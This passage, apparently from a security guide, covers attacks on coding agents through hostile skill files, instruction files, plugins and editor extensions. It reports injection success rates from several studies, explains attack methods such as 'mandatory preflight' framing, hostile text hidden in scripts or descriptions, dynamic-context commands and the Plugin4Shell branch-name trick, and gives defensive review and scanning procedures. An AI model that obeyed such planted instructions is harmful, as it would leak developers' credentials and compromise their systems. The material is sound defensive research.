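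| Model | Succeeded in a single run | Succeeded in at least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |

The two columns used different sets of instructions, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Still, an attacker who can test several versions of a skill will probably do better than the single-run figures suggest. The smallest Claude model did best, so a larger or more expensive model isn't necessarily safer.

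The other instructions, like the backup, were harmful only in some contexts. Without a policy to guide them, models carried these out in between 41% (Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. These figures are harder to interpret, because a model that makes a requested backup hasn't clearly done anything wrong. The researchers therefore added a rule to the system prompt that explicitly forbade the action. The rule helped some models, including Sonnet 4.5, but had little effect on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

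The benchmark results also suggest that reviewers should look hardest at separate scripts and the skill's description. Context-dependent attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful part was in a separate script, compared with 53.8% when it was written out in SKILL.md. Models often ran the script without reading it. With the forbidding rule in place, adding a hostile sentence to the skill's description raised the average success rate across three models from 26.1% to 43.7%. The description reaches the model at startup, before the user's task, and may make the later instruction seem like a normal part of the skill.

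In August 2026, Yang, Fu and colleagues reported much higher rates in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. They took 471 shell commands from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of attack techniques for testing defences. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description for every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a "mandatory preflight" step. The researchers then asked two agents to build a simple web app. By their count, the files exploited Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3 Flash) in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code (running Qwen3-Coder-Plus) in 72% to 74%.

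"Exploited" here mostly means that the agent said it would run the command. The researchers confirmed that a command had executed in only one of 5,629 completed runs. They attribute this to their test setup, which stopped each agent after 120 seconds and restricted what it could write. That may well be right, but the rate of real damage is still unknown.

The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the agents approved every action automatically and the task told them to read the whole directory and carry out the necessary steps. The transcripts were also hard to judge. Three automated judges classed 22%, 72% and 95% of the same Qwen Code runs as exploited, and a human check of a sample supported a figure near 71%.

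The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 2% of runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the hostile step or mentioned it and moved on. So an uneventful session with a new skill doesn't show that the model examined the skill and found it safe.

### Results on newer models

*SkillSecurer* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a second agent watched each attack and rewrote the hostile SKILL.md to make the next one more effective. These attacks succeeded in 34% to 57% of cases against Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any model in *Skill-Inject*.

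In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), researchers put hostile text at the start of CLAUDE.md that led the agent to use a package with a slightly altered name, such as `numpy_hl` instead of `numpy`. An attacker could publish a package under the altered name. The attack succeeded in 31% to 59% of cases in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, depending on the test. The researchers had refined the text on a different agent, OpenHands, so an attacker may not need to know which agent the victim uses. A reviewer looking for suspicious shell commands could miss this attack, because the instruction concerns only the name of a library.

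Whether an attack succeeds also depends on what the user asks the agent to do. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested poisoned repositories in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Attacks succeeded most often, and the agents raised the fewest alarms, when the user asked them to run the project's tests. Codex with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 was the most vulnerable, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. Running the tests is often the first thing a developer asks for in a new project, so it is safest to read the files before making any request.

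Hostile text can also appear outside the files that agents load automatically. In July 2026, Khlaaf and Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, asked agents to check a third-party library for security problems. According to The Hacker News (2026), the library's README recommended a script as a security check, and the agent ran it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists the affected models as Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex. A coding agent with permission to run commands is therefore a poor tool for deciding whether an unfamiliar project is safe.

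*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers collected 43 real attempts at hidden prompt injection on GitHub and replayed them against five current models. Four of the models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never carried out a hostile instruction. The other, a small, fast model, did so in about one case in five, mostly while acting as an agent that sorts new issues. Developers often choose such models for this work because they are cheap to run on every issue.

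This is good evidence that current models resist the attacks people were actually using, but weaker evidence about skills and instruction files, since many of the attempts targeted issue sorting. The researchers took one response per attack and gave the models imitation tools. Unlike the attackers in the tests on Sonnet 4.6, they didn't keep rewriting the text until it worked. The drawback of the models' resistance is that hostile text could still stop useful work. Opus 5.5 gave no answer at all in 22 of the 43 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 gave none in 16.

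Removing HTML comments before the model read the text stopped all 43 attacks. It would also have removed any legitimate instructions that a project kept in comments. That loss is small for a team that doesn't keep instructions there.

### Clawsights and the refusal that comes too late

Datadog Security Labs tested Clawsights, a leaderboard skill that people could install from a public GitHub repository. It uploaded the user's GitHub token along with a report on their use of Claude Code. A GitHub token can give access to private repositories and packages, depending on its permissions.

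A careful reader could have spotted the theft without running anything, because a leaderboard can identify people by user name and doesn't need a credential that gives access to their repositories. The request for a GitHub login seemed reasonable because the upload needed some way to identify the user.

In Datadog's tests, Opus 4.6 refused the skill and Opus 4.7 ran it. Datadog presents this as an observation about its own tests, not a guarantee about either model. Even so, a team shouldn't assume that a skill one model refused will remain harmless after an upgrade.

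With dynamic context, the harness runs each command in the text and replaces it with the output. The model normally never sees the command and can't reliably tell what ran, so its judgment can't stop a hostile command. An ordinary use of the feature is in a skill for summarising pull requests, which can fetch the latest changes so that the model doesn't have to ask for them.

In Datadog's second test, the model refused only after the commands had run, but a user who read the refusal would reasonably have thought that nothing had happened. If a model refuses a skill that contains dynamic context, the user should assume that the commands ran and replace any credentials those commands could have reached.

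Claude Code checks permissions before running these commands, but the file that contains them can also grant the permission. Datadog's version used the `allowed-tools` field to approve every Bash command in advance. An organisation's deny rules still apply, and a managed setting can turn off dynamic context.

### A procedure for reading the files

Work on a copy that no agent or editor has opened, preferably on a disposable machine. The commands below only search and display text.

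1. **Find every file that an agent could load.** This command searches all subfolders and ignores differences between capital and small letters:

   ```
   find . \( -iname 'AGENTS*.md' -o -iname 'CLAUDE*.md' \
     -o -iname 'GEMINI.md' -o -iname 'copilot-instructions.md' \
     -o -iname 'SKILL.md' -o -path '*/.cursor/rules/*' \)
   ```

   Add any other instruction file names that `.codex/config.toml` specifies. Read the README as well, because an agent will probably open it.

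2. **Reveal hidden characters.** Save this script outside the project as `show-hidden.py`. It lists each line that contains anything other than tabs and the printable characters of plain English text:

   ```
   import pathlib
   import sys

   for name in sys.argv[1:]:
       text = pathlib.Path(name).read_text(encoding="utf-8", errors="replace")
       for number, line in enumerate(text.split("\n"), 1):
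           found = {f"U+{ord(c):04X}" for c in line
                    if c != "\t" and not " " <= c <= "~"}
           if found:
               print(name, number, *sorted(found))
   ```

The command to run the script is `python3 -I`, followed by the script's path and the files to check. The `-I` option stops Python from loading modules from the project or from folders named in environment variables.

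The results will include accented letters, curly quotation marks and emoji, which are usually harmless. Codes from U+E0000 to U+E007F are tag characters, which have almost no legitimate use in these files except in a few flag emoji. Codes from U+200B to U+200F, U+202A to U+202E and U+2060 to U+2069 include zero-width characters and marks that change the direction of text. Some languages and emoji need a few of these, but a long run of them in an English file is a strong reason to reject the file.

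3. **Read the raw text to the end.** Include HTML comments, and scroll sideways in case a long run of spaces has pushed text out of view. The hostile part of the Downloads file came after pages of dull advice. For each instruction, work out what the agent would read, what it would change and where it would send anything. Question requests to install a package, edit the agent's own settings, use a credential, contact a new address or leave something out of the reply to the user. Check the spelling of package names too.

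4. **Follow every reference.** Open each script, document and further skill that the text mentions, then repeat the process for the files that those mention. In Claude Code, CLAUDE.md can also import another file by giving its path after an `@` sign. If a reference leads to a web page, its owner can change the instructions after the review, so copy the reviewed text into the project or remove the reference.

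5. **List the tool permissions.** Read the whole block of fields at the top of each SKILL.md, since a list can continue over several lines. Compare `allowed-tools` with what the skill is for. A skill that formats release notes may need to read the Git history, but it doesn't need permission to run every shell command.

6. **Find commands that run at load time.** This search covers dynamic context, permissions and hooks in Markdown files:

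   ```
   grep -rnE --include='*.md' '!`|`!|allowed-tools|hooks:' .
   ```

Reviewers should read every search match in a skill or custom command, even if the command looks familiar. Datadog offers narrower searches for network tools and common places to keep secrets, but warns that aliases, wrapper scripts and encoded text can evade them. Automated scanners can help with a large collection of skills, but they also miss attacks.

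Here is a harmless skill that contains something to check at each of the last four steps:

```
---
name: release-notes
description: Use when writing release notes for the parcel API.
allowed-tools: Bash(*)
---
Recent changes: !`git log --oneline -5`

Follow the style in references/style.md.
Run scripts/check.sh before you finish.
<!-- Maintainers: review the style guide each spring. -->
```

The comment is harmless, but a reviewer using the formatted view would not have seen it. The skill refers to two other files, so the review isn't finished until someone has read both. `Bash(*)` approves every shell command, far more than the task requires, so the reviewer should ask for a narrower permission. The harness runs `git log` as soon as someone uses the skill. That command normally only displays history, but a hostile Git configuration could make it start another program, so its safety depends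 partly on how the user obtained the project.

If the reviewer can't explain what an instruction is for, the team should remove it or ask its author. This is a better test than whether the text looks malicious, because a well-written attack will look like advice.

In unattended mode, the user has no later chance to object. Backslash Security, another security company, used an AGENTS.md file to attack Codex in this mode. OpenAI has since blocked the specific text, but Backslash reports that Codex's safety checks still depend on the mode it runs in. Backslash recommends auditing instruction files as carefully as a Makefile, which contains a project's build commands, and not using unattended mode on other people's repositories.

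Files can also change between the review and the session. In April 2026, NVIDIA described an attack in which a compromised dependency wrote a new AGENTS.md during the project's build. The attacker could already run code, but the file also let them influence Codex's later changes. To catch this, the reviewer should install dependencies and build the project on the disposable machine, then repeat the search for instruction files and compare their contents with the reviewed copies before starting an agent. Checking only for uncommitted changes in Git isn't enough, because the project's ignore rules can exclude a file that the agent will still load.

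## Installing skills, plugins and editor extensions

A hostile project affects the people who open it, but a skill, plugin or editor extension that a developer installs for their own account is available in every project they work on, including their employer's. Developers usually choose these components by name, description and popularity, and often don't read the files. Even if someone reviews a component, its author can often change it afterwards.

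### From the author to the agent

A plugin marketplace is usually a catalogue file. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), each entry gives the location from which the agent fetches a plugin, often a Git repository. That repository may belong to the plugin's author, in which case the marketplace's owner controls the list but not the code. Some agents can also install plugins without a catalogue. Users of Copilot's command-line version can install a plugin by typing the owner and name of its repository (GitHub, 2026), so only the user has a chance to review it.

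Some plugin marketplaces have a maintainer read each addition as a pull request, some check additions with a scanner, and others only index public repositories. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* states that companies overwhelmingly install plugins and skills from open community marketplaces rather than vetted ones. AIR sells a vetted marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

The plugin below is harmless and uses Claude Code's layout. A developer might install it to get help with release notes:

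```
release-helper/
  .claude-plugin/plugin.json
  skills/release-notes/SKILL.md
  skills/release-notes/scripts/check.sh
  hooks/hooks.json
  .mcp.json
```

A developer may install a plugin for its skill, but the same installation can also add a hook and an MCP server, which both run with the developer's permissions. A hostile plugin can therefore read the developer's SSH keys or reach the company's internal systems without bypassing any protection.

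Red Hat (2026) describes trust in plugins as transitive. A skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, although the user agreed only to the installation. Red Hat also cites researchers at PromptArmor who demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that exploits this trust.

A plugin can do harm even without hooks or servers. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes how a skill from a marketplace can influence which packages Claude Code adds to a project. Any hostile package added this way becomes part of the product and remains there after the plugin is uninstalled.

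Plugins are also becoming easier to move between agents. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Vercel and Cursor's developer Anysphere published a shared format, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026. The format packages skills and MCP server configurations together. A team can review one package for use in several agents, but a malicious package can also reach them all.

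A catalogue can pin a plugin to one commit, and Copilot's command-line version added this option in 1.0.70, according to its release notes, *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*. Red Hat's warning that plugin updates have no version pinning or content check applies to unpinned plugins. Anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is on the repository's main branch at that moment. A marketplace may pin some plugins and not others, so users should check each entry.

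### Skills that changed after the review

In June 2026, AIR tested how far a deceptive skill could spread. The company built a skill called `brand-landingpage`, got it into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR counted about 26,000 agents reached by the skill, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill collected each user's email address and did nothing else.

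*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's pull request and review on GitHub. The file directed the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. AIR left harmless instructions there during the review and replaced them later. Every scanner that AIR tried passed the skill, and a human reviewer would have found nothing hostile in the file either. Pinning the skill to a commit wouldn't have helped, because the file in the repository never had to change. The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR alone, but the method works regardless of that number.

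Criminals have used a similar delay. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers a campaign that Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company selling agent security, reported in August 2026. The attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Downloads don't measure the number of victims, since one person or automated system can download a skill many times, and some downloads may predate the hostile code.

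A hostile skill can also do its advertised job well. On 26 November 2026, AIR reported a campaign, which it named TrojanPony, that used 487 public GitHub repositories. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) describes working copies of popular skills, including `ponytail` and `andrej-karpathy-skills`, that the attackers presented as improved versions. Each copy also contained a renamed but genuine, signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, next to a malicious library. The updater loaded the library, which weakened Windows' defences and installed a program that steals credentials. Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026) reports in *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* that the attackers later infected other software projects.

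A careful reviewer had a good chance of spotting TrojanPony, because a coding skill made of instructions and scripts has no obvious need for a Windows program and a `.dll` library. The program's valid signature proved that Notepad++'s developers had made it, but did not cover the library beside it.

### How many skills are malicious

Published estimates of the share of skills that are unsafe range from a fraction of one per cent to more than a third. The highest figures count skills with a weakness that a careless author could introduce, such as a password left in a script or an instruction to install an unpinned package. They do not measure how many skills are malicious, meaning built to harm their users.

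*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu et al., 2026) analysed 31,132 of the 42,447 skills collected from two marketplaces, using an automated tool that searched for 14 patterns related to prompt injection, data theft, excessive privileges and unsafe dependencies. The tool found at least one pattern in 26.1% of the skills analysed. In 5.2%, it found a severe pattern that strongly suggested malicious intent, but the researchers didn't confirm intent for each skill. The odds of a weakness were about twice as high for skills with scripts as for those with only instructions.

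In a February 2026 study, researchers looked for malicious skills among 98,380 from two community registries. They checked how suspicious ones behaved and confirmed 157 as malicious. One was presented as a calculator, but its script gave an outsider remote control of the computer. A single attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157.

Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, audited 3,984 skills. It found some kind of security issue in more than a third of them and, with human review, confirmed malicious instructions in 76. The largest sample comes from the antivirus company ESET, which has scanned nearly 900,000 skills since March 2026, according to Live in the Future.

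| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 from two marketplaces | Any weakness the tool recognised | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same | Severe patterns that suggest malicious intent | 5.2% |
| February 2026 study | 98,380 from two registries | Confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub | Any security issue | 1,467 (36.8%) |
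| Snyk | The same | At least one critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk | The same | Malicious instructions, confirmed with human review | 76 (1.9%) |
| ESET, via Live in the Future | Nearly 900,000 | Malicious, by ESET's own judgement | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |

Even the rates for malicious skills differ about twelvefold between the February study and Snyk's audit. Where the skills came from probably explains much of this. Snyk took its sample from ClawHub, a registry attackers were targeting at the time. It also counted copies of a malicious skill republished under a new name or author as separate skills, which raises the total when one attacker uploads many copies.

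The February study used a stricter standard, so its count of 157 is better read as a minimum. The count would leave out a skill that behaves well during a test, as AIR's did during its review.

A scanner's flag is much weaker evidence. Another research team examined the repositories around 2,887 flagged skills and found that only 15 skills (0.52%) still belonged to a suspicious repository. That percentage covers only flagged skills, so it is not comparable with the rates for whole registries.

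None of these studies measures how likely a developer is to install something malicious. Most skills have few users, but one successful fake can reach thousands. A low percentage of malicious skills across a registry therefore doesn't mean the risk is low for someone choosing a skill from an advertisement or a list of "improved" versions.

ClawHub's problems are also better evidence of the risk to its own users than of the risk to coding agents. It is the skill registry for OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on a user's computer. Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026) describes a campaign there that spread Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It took cryptocurrency keys, saved passwords and SSH keys, and some skills also gave the attackers remote access. The campaign's 341 skills and Snyk's 76 are separate counts with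 different criteria, so they shouldn't be added together.

### Takeovers of existing repositories

An attacker who takes over the repository behind a popular skill can change its code while the marketplace entry keeps its name, stars and good reviews, so the attacker doesn't have to attract users. One way to take over a repository is to claim its address after the owner has renamed or deleted their account. Researchers who examined scanner-flagged skills found seven abandoned repositories open to takeover.

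AIR reports the hijacking of 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents, and calls this SkillJacking. In its article on Plugin4Shell, the company says the skills "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" but does not say who did it. AIR presents SkillJacking as a follow-up to its own test skill, so the takeovers may have been a demonstration. The figures show how many agents depended on repositories that someone could seize, not that criminals compromised 134,000 computers.

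Four coding agents accepted a pin without checking that they had received the right commit, so pinning may not protect their users from an attacker who takes over a repository. Pinning should stop the attacker from changing what existing users receive, because Git computes a commit's hash from its contents and history, so changed code has a different hash. If the marketplace has pinned the reviewed commit and the new owner deletes it, the installation should fail.

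### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR published on 17 September 2026, affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. It let whoever controlled a plugin's repository replace a pinned plugin with other code. An attacker could gain that control by writing the plugin, stealing a maintainer's account or taking over the repository.

The first three agents installed a pinned plugin by passing its pinned hash to `git checkout`. That command also accepts the name of a branch, which is a movable label for a line of work. A branch can have almost any name, including 40 characters that look like a hash. If a branch and a commit both match, `git checkout` uses the branch. An attacker could therefore name the repository's default branch after the pinned hash. In that case, the agents installed the code from the branch but still reported the pinned commit.

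Gemini CLI had a variant of the same flaw. It fetched the correct commit, which Git stores under the temporary name `FETCH_HEAD`, and then checked out that name. If the repository's default branch was also called `FETCH_HEAD`, Gemini CLI checked out that branch instead.

All four agents needed the same check. After the checkout, the harness should read the folder's current commit from Git, compare it with the pinned commit, and stop if they differ. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as a one-line fix.

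| Product | Fixed version | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Fixed; Anthropic confirmed it to AIR |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Fixed; the changelog mentions the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Treat as exposed |
| Gemini CLI | None | Exposed; Google will not fix it |

Codex version 0.131.0 fixed the GitSpawn flaw in the command line, but it does not include this later fix.

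Copilot's status is the least certain. Constantin reported on 21 September that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had shipped no fix. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists many changes from late November, but no check of a plugin's commit. An earlier release may have added the check without an announcement, as happened with Claude Code. Digital Matters found that GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to branch changes, so that description isn't proof of a fix.

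Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product for most users. Anyone who moves to Antigravity CLI should ask Google whether the tool verifies pinned commits.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the agent automatically installs the replacement for anyone who already has the plugin. The company's figure of millions of affected agents is an estimate of exposure, not a count of victims. According to its article, GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the Copilot version of the attack needs a plugin on another host. Copilot users can therefore greatly reduce the risk by installing plugins only from GitHub. This doesn't help Gemini CLI users, because GitHub allows a branch called `FETCH_HEAD`.

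Companies may not get an automatic warning about old versions. Digital Matters found no CVE number for the flaw and no advisory from any of the four vendors, so tools that detect outdated software by CVE number can't flag those versions. Administrators have to check the version numbers directly.

### Editor extensions

An editor extension can do harm even if the user never opens a coding agent. Cursor and several other editors are modified versions of Visual Studio Code, but they get their extensions from the Eclipse Foundation's Open VSX registry instead of Microsoft's marketplace. The same extension name can therefore belong to different people in the two places.

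Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that the security firm Koi found a flaw in how Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae recommended extensions. The editors had inherited Microsoft's list of recommended extensions, but some of those extensions didn't exist on Open VSX. Anyone could register the missing names, and the editors would then recommend that person's version.

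In *Flawed extension scanning*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reported a case of a reclaimed name. The user had an extension called `micnil/vscode-checkpoints` in Visual Studio Code. Someone else had claimed that name on Open VSX, and Cursor installed that person's version when it transferred the user's extensions. The user examined its disguised code and found that it sent data to an outside website. This is one person's analysis, but many people transfer their extensions when they switch editors.

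Attackers also copy extensions under similar names. In June 2026, Pluto Security described a campaign on Open VSX that included extensions with names related to Claude, Gemini and Cursor. Many of the campaign's extensions listed the genuine project's repository as their source, although an unrelated or unverified account had published them. In the samples that Pluto understood best, the attackers had made only a small change to the original code. A link to a respected repository is therefore no evidence that the extension came from it. Confirmation has to come from the genuine project's own site, which should name the extension and its publisher.

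That check fails if an attacker steals the real publisher's credentials. Pillar Security describes an automated attack on Aqua Security's Trivy, a popular security scanner. The attacker stole marketplace credentials and published a malicious Visual Studio Code extension. The extension started any of five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, with permission checks relaxed as far as possible, and prompted them to collect the developer's SSH keys and other secrets. An extension can therefore misuse a coding agent even if the developer installed that agent from its real vendor.

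The Eclipse Foundation announced in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that it would scan extensions when authors publish them. Pluto's copycats were on the registry eight months later, so users still need to check each extension's publisher themselves.

### A procedure for installing a component

The steps below apply to skills, plugins and editor extensions, although usually only skills and plugins can provide a Git commit. The first step is to decide whether the component is necessary. A skill that contains a page of advice is often easier to rewrite than to review, and no outside author can change the rewritten copy.

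1. Identify the publisher. Start from the project's official website and follow its link to the repository or extension, because a search result or an advertisement may lead to a copy. Compare the full publisher name, not just the display name. Be wary of an "improved" edition from an unfamiliar account, a repository that recently changed owner, and a publisher with no history. Stars and downloads are weak evidence, as AIR's test showed.

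2. Get the exact version without installing it. Choose a commit and write down its full 40-character hash. On a disposable machine, replace `FULL_HASH` in these commands with that value:

   ```
   git clone --no-checkout git@code.example:team/release-helper.git reviewed
   cd reviewed
   git checkout --detach FULL_HASH
   git rev-parse HEAD
   ```

The last command prints the hash of the commit actually in the folder. If it differs from the hash you wrote down, the installation should not continue. The four agents lacked this check.

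3. Review the whole package. List its hooks, MCP servers, scripts and permissions, and decide whether its purpose justifies each one. Read its skills as closely as a project's instruction files. Reject a skill that fetches instructions from the web, and question any compiled program, such as an `.exe` or `.dll` file. Also look for packages that the component downloads when it runs, since a pin on the plugin doesn't fix their versions. For an editor extension, download the package file and inspect that, because the published package may not match the source code in the repository.

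4. Install the copy that you reviewed. Claude Code and Copilot's command-line version have a `--plugin-dir` option that loads a plugin from a folder on the computer, so the agent doesn't have to fetch it again. A team can copy the reviewed plugin into a repository that it controls and point its marketplace there. This protects against a takeover of the author's repository, and against Plugin4Shell as long as nobody hostile can write to the team's copy. If you install from an outside marketplace instead, use a fixed version of the agent and compare the installed files with the reviewed ones before starting a new session:

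   ```
   diff -r -x .git reviewed installed
   ```

Here `installed` stands for the folder where the agent keeps the plugin. The command prints nothing if the files match. Some agents add their own files, so a difference needs an explanation but isn't always a sign of an attack.

5. Set an update policy. Turn off automatic updates for components from outside the organisation, where the agent or editor allows it, and repeat the review for each new version. Reading the changes since the last reviewed commit is usually enough. Waiting a few days gives other people time to discover a hostile update, but it isn't a complete answer, because the TrojanPony campaign lasted about five months before AIR exposed it. Don't wait if the update fixes a known security flaw in the component.

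6. Plan for removal. Keep a list of each component's source, hash, installation date and reviewer, along with the computers and projects that use it. Someone will need that list if the component turns out to be malicious. After Zenity reported the credential-stealing skills in August, GitHub and the web-hosting company Vercel took them down within 12 hours. But according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, anyone who had already installed one had to remove it by hand.

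Removing a component requires uninstalling it from every agent and editor that has it, deleting any copies in personal and project skill folders, and removing it from the project's shared settings. If it stays in the shared settings, the agent may enable it again for colleagues. If a malicious component may have run, users should treat the computer as compromised, because uninstalling the component doesn't recover stolen credentials or remove other programs it installed.

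## Scanning configuration and skills automatically

A person can read one skill closely, but not every skill in a marketplace or every change to a busy project. Scanners can check that many files, and several marketplaces run them on submitted skills, but the results can be hard to act on. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) collected scan reports for about 85,000 skills on ClawHub. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, one of the scanners used there, advised against installing 45.8% of them, far more than any study has confirmed as malicious.

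### What each kind of scanner can see

The simplest scanners search for text patterns, such as a download command or the path of a credentials file. They are fast and give the same result each time. But a pattern doesn't show what a command is for, and it can easily miss an attack written in ordinary prose. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft pattern scanner for open-source packages on 140 skills. On average, it raised more alerts for a harmless skill (11.7) than for a malicious one (6.3).

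A structural check reads a settings file field by field and applies the coding agent's own rules to it. It can report that a permission rule approves every shell command, or that an MCP server isn't pinned to a version. The check works well for fields with a fixed meaning, but not for prose or for the script that a hook runs.

A language model can compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose. Yang, Ying and colleagues tested scanners with and without a model on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. In the table, the catch rate is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills flagged. The ranges show results across three models.

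| Scanner | Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | Patterns | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Patterns | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Patterns | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Patterns and model | 88.1% to 95.1% | 16.6% to 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Patterns | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Patterns and model | 68.7% to 94.2% | 7.0% to 22.2% |
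| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 79.8% to 87.5% | 7.3% to 13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Model | 92.4% to 94.6% | 6.3% to 30.8% |

Adding a model raised the catch rate, but a more expensive model wasn't always better. Of the three models tested with skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 had the highest false-alarm rate and cost about $0.51 per skill, while Qwen3.6, which anyone can download and run, had the lowest and cost about a tenth of a cent.

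A model's verdict can also change between runs. When the researchers scanned a set of difficult real-world skills three times, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64.3% of them. A high catch rate also means little if a scanner flags almost everything. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested SkillSpector on skills that change how much human oversight an agent has. When SkillSpector used a model, it flagged 90% of the skills that loosened oversight, but also 79% of those that tightened it.

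The fourth kind of scanner runs the skill in an isolated test environment and records what happens. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) ran the same task with and without each skill, in an environment with decoys such as fake credentials. Anything that happened in both runs came from the task or the agent, not the skill. One skill was described as asking before it deleted temporary files, but in the test it deleted them without asking.

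On a benchmark of harmful and harmless skills, SkillSentry caught 96.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones. It took about two minutes per skill, compared with a few seconds for a pattern search. Before its trial runs, it needed to read the skill's files to work out what might trigger harmful behaviour. Without that step, trial runs caught only 4% to 8% of harmful skills on two benchmarks.

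### Risky settings in 3,171 repositories

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) used structural checks to measure how often public projects contain risky agent settings. In the title, "harness" means the configuration, not the vendor's program. The researchers, who work for Red Hat, used an open-source scanner called harness-eval. They found candidate repositories through GitHub topics, README files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, then removed those with little agent configuration. That left 2,660 setups that each combine at least two kinds of component, and 511 collections of five or more skills.

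The researchers started with 31 rules and kept six. Each of the six had produced at least 50 findings, a second program had reproduced nearly all of those findings, and a review had upheld most of them. Three rules concern security, and the other three concern missing descriptions or formatting.

| Finding | Setups | Collections |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 0 |
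| Settings that approve a broad class of commands | 67 (2.5%) | 0 |
| Skill that approves a broad class of tools | 101 (3.8%) | 19 (3.7%) |
| **Any of these three** | **409 (15.4%)** | **19 (3.7%)** |
| Subagent without a description | 22 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Skill without frontmatter | 60 (2.3%) | 18 (3.5%) |
| Skill with frontmatter but no description | 4 (0.2%) | 0 |
| **Any of the six** | **475 (17.9%)** | **35 (6.8%)** |

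Collections have no MCP servers or settings files by definition, so their zeros in the first two rows are not evidence that they are safer. Among the 1,063 setups that configured MCP servers, 24.5% had at least one without a pinned version. A typical example is `npx -y @scope/server`. Adding a version, as in `npx -y @scope/server@1.4.2`, pins the package but not its dependencies.

Kapner and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse in a scan report: whether the setting is in the file, what the agent's documentation says it does, and whether it takes effect on someone's computer. They measured the first and checked documentation for the second, but did not measure the third. A team may have deliberately chosen a broad permission and confined the agent in a sandbox, or the organisation's policy may override the setting. The 15.4% is therefore the share of setups with something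 to review, not the share that would harm a user.

The study's scanner made a mistake on the second question. It treated permission for any `find` command as permission to run any program, because `find` can start other programs. But Claude Code does not automatically approve that use of `find`. The researchers' second program had the same error, so both gave the same wrong answer. Correcting it removed 62 findings. A scanner therefore needs rules for each agent, and these need updating when the agent changes.

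### SkillGate's two stages

Sending every skill to a language model is slow and expensive, while a pattern search raises too many false alarms. SkillGate, an open-source program that checks skills before an agent loads them, uses patterns to decide which skills need a model. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, describe two stages:

1. SkillGate searches the skill's Markdown text for 530 patterns. If it finds none, it lets the skill through without using a model.
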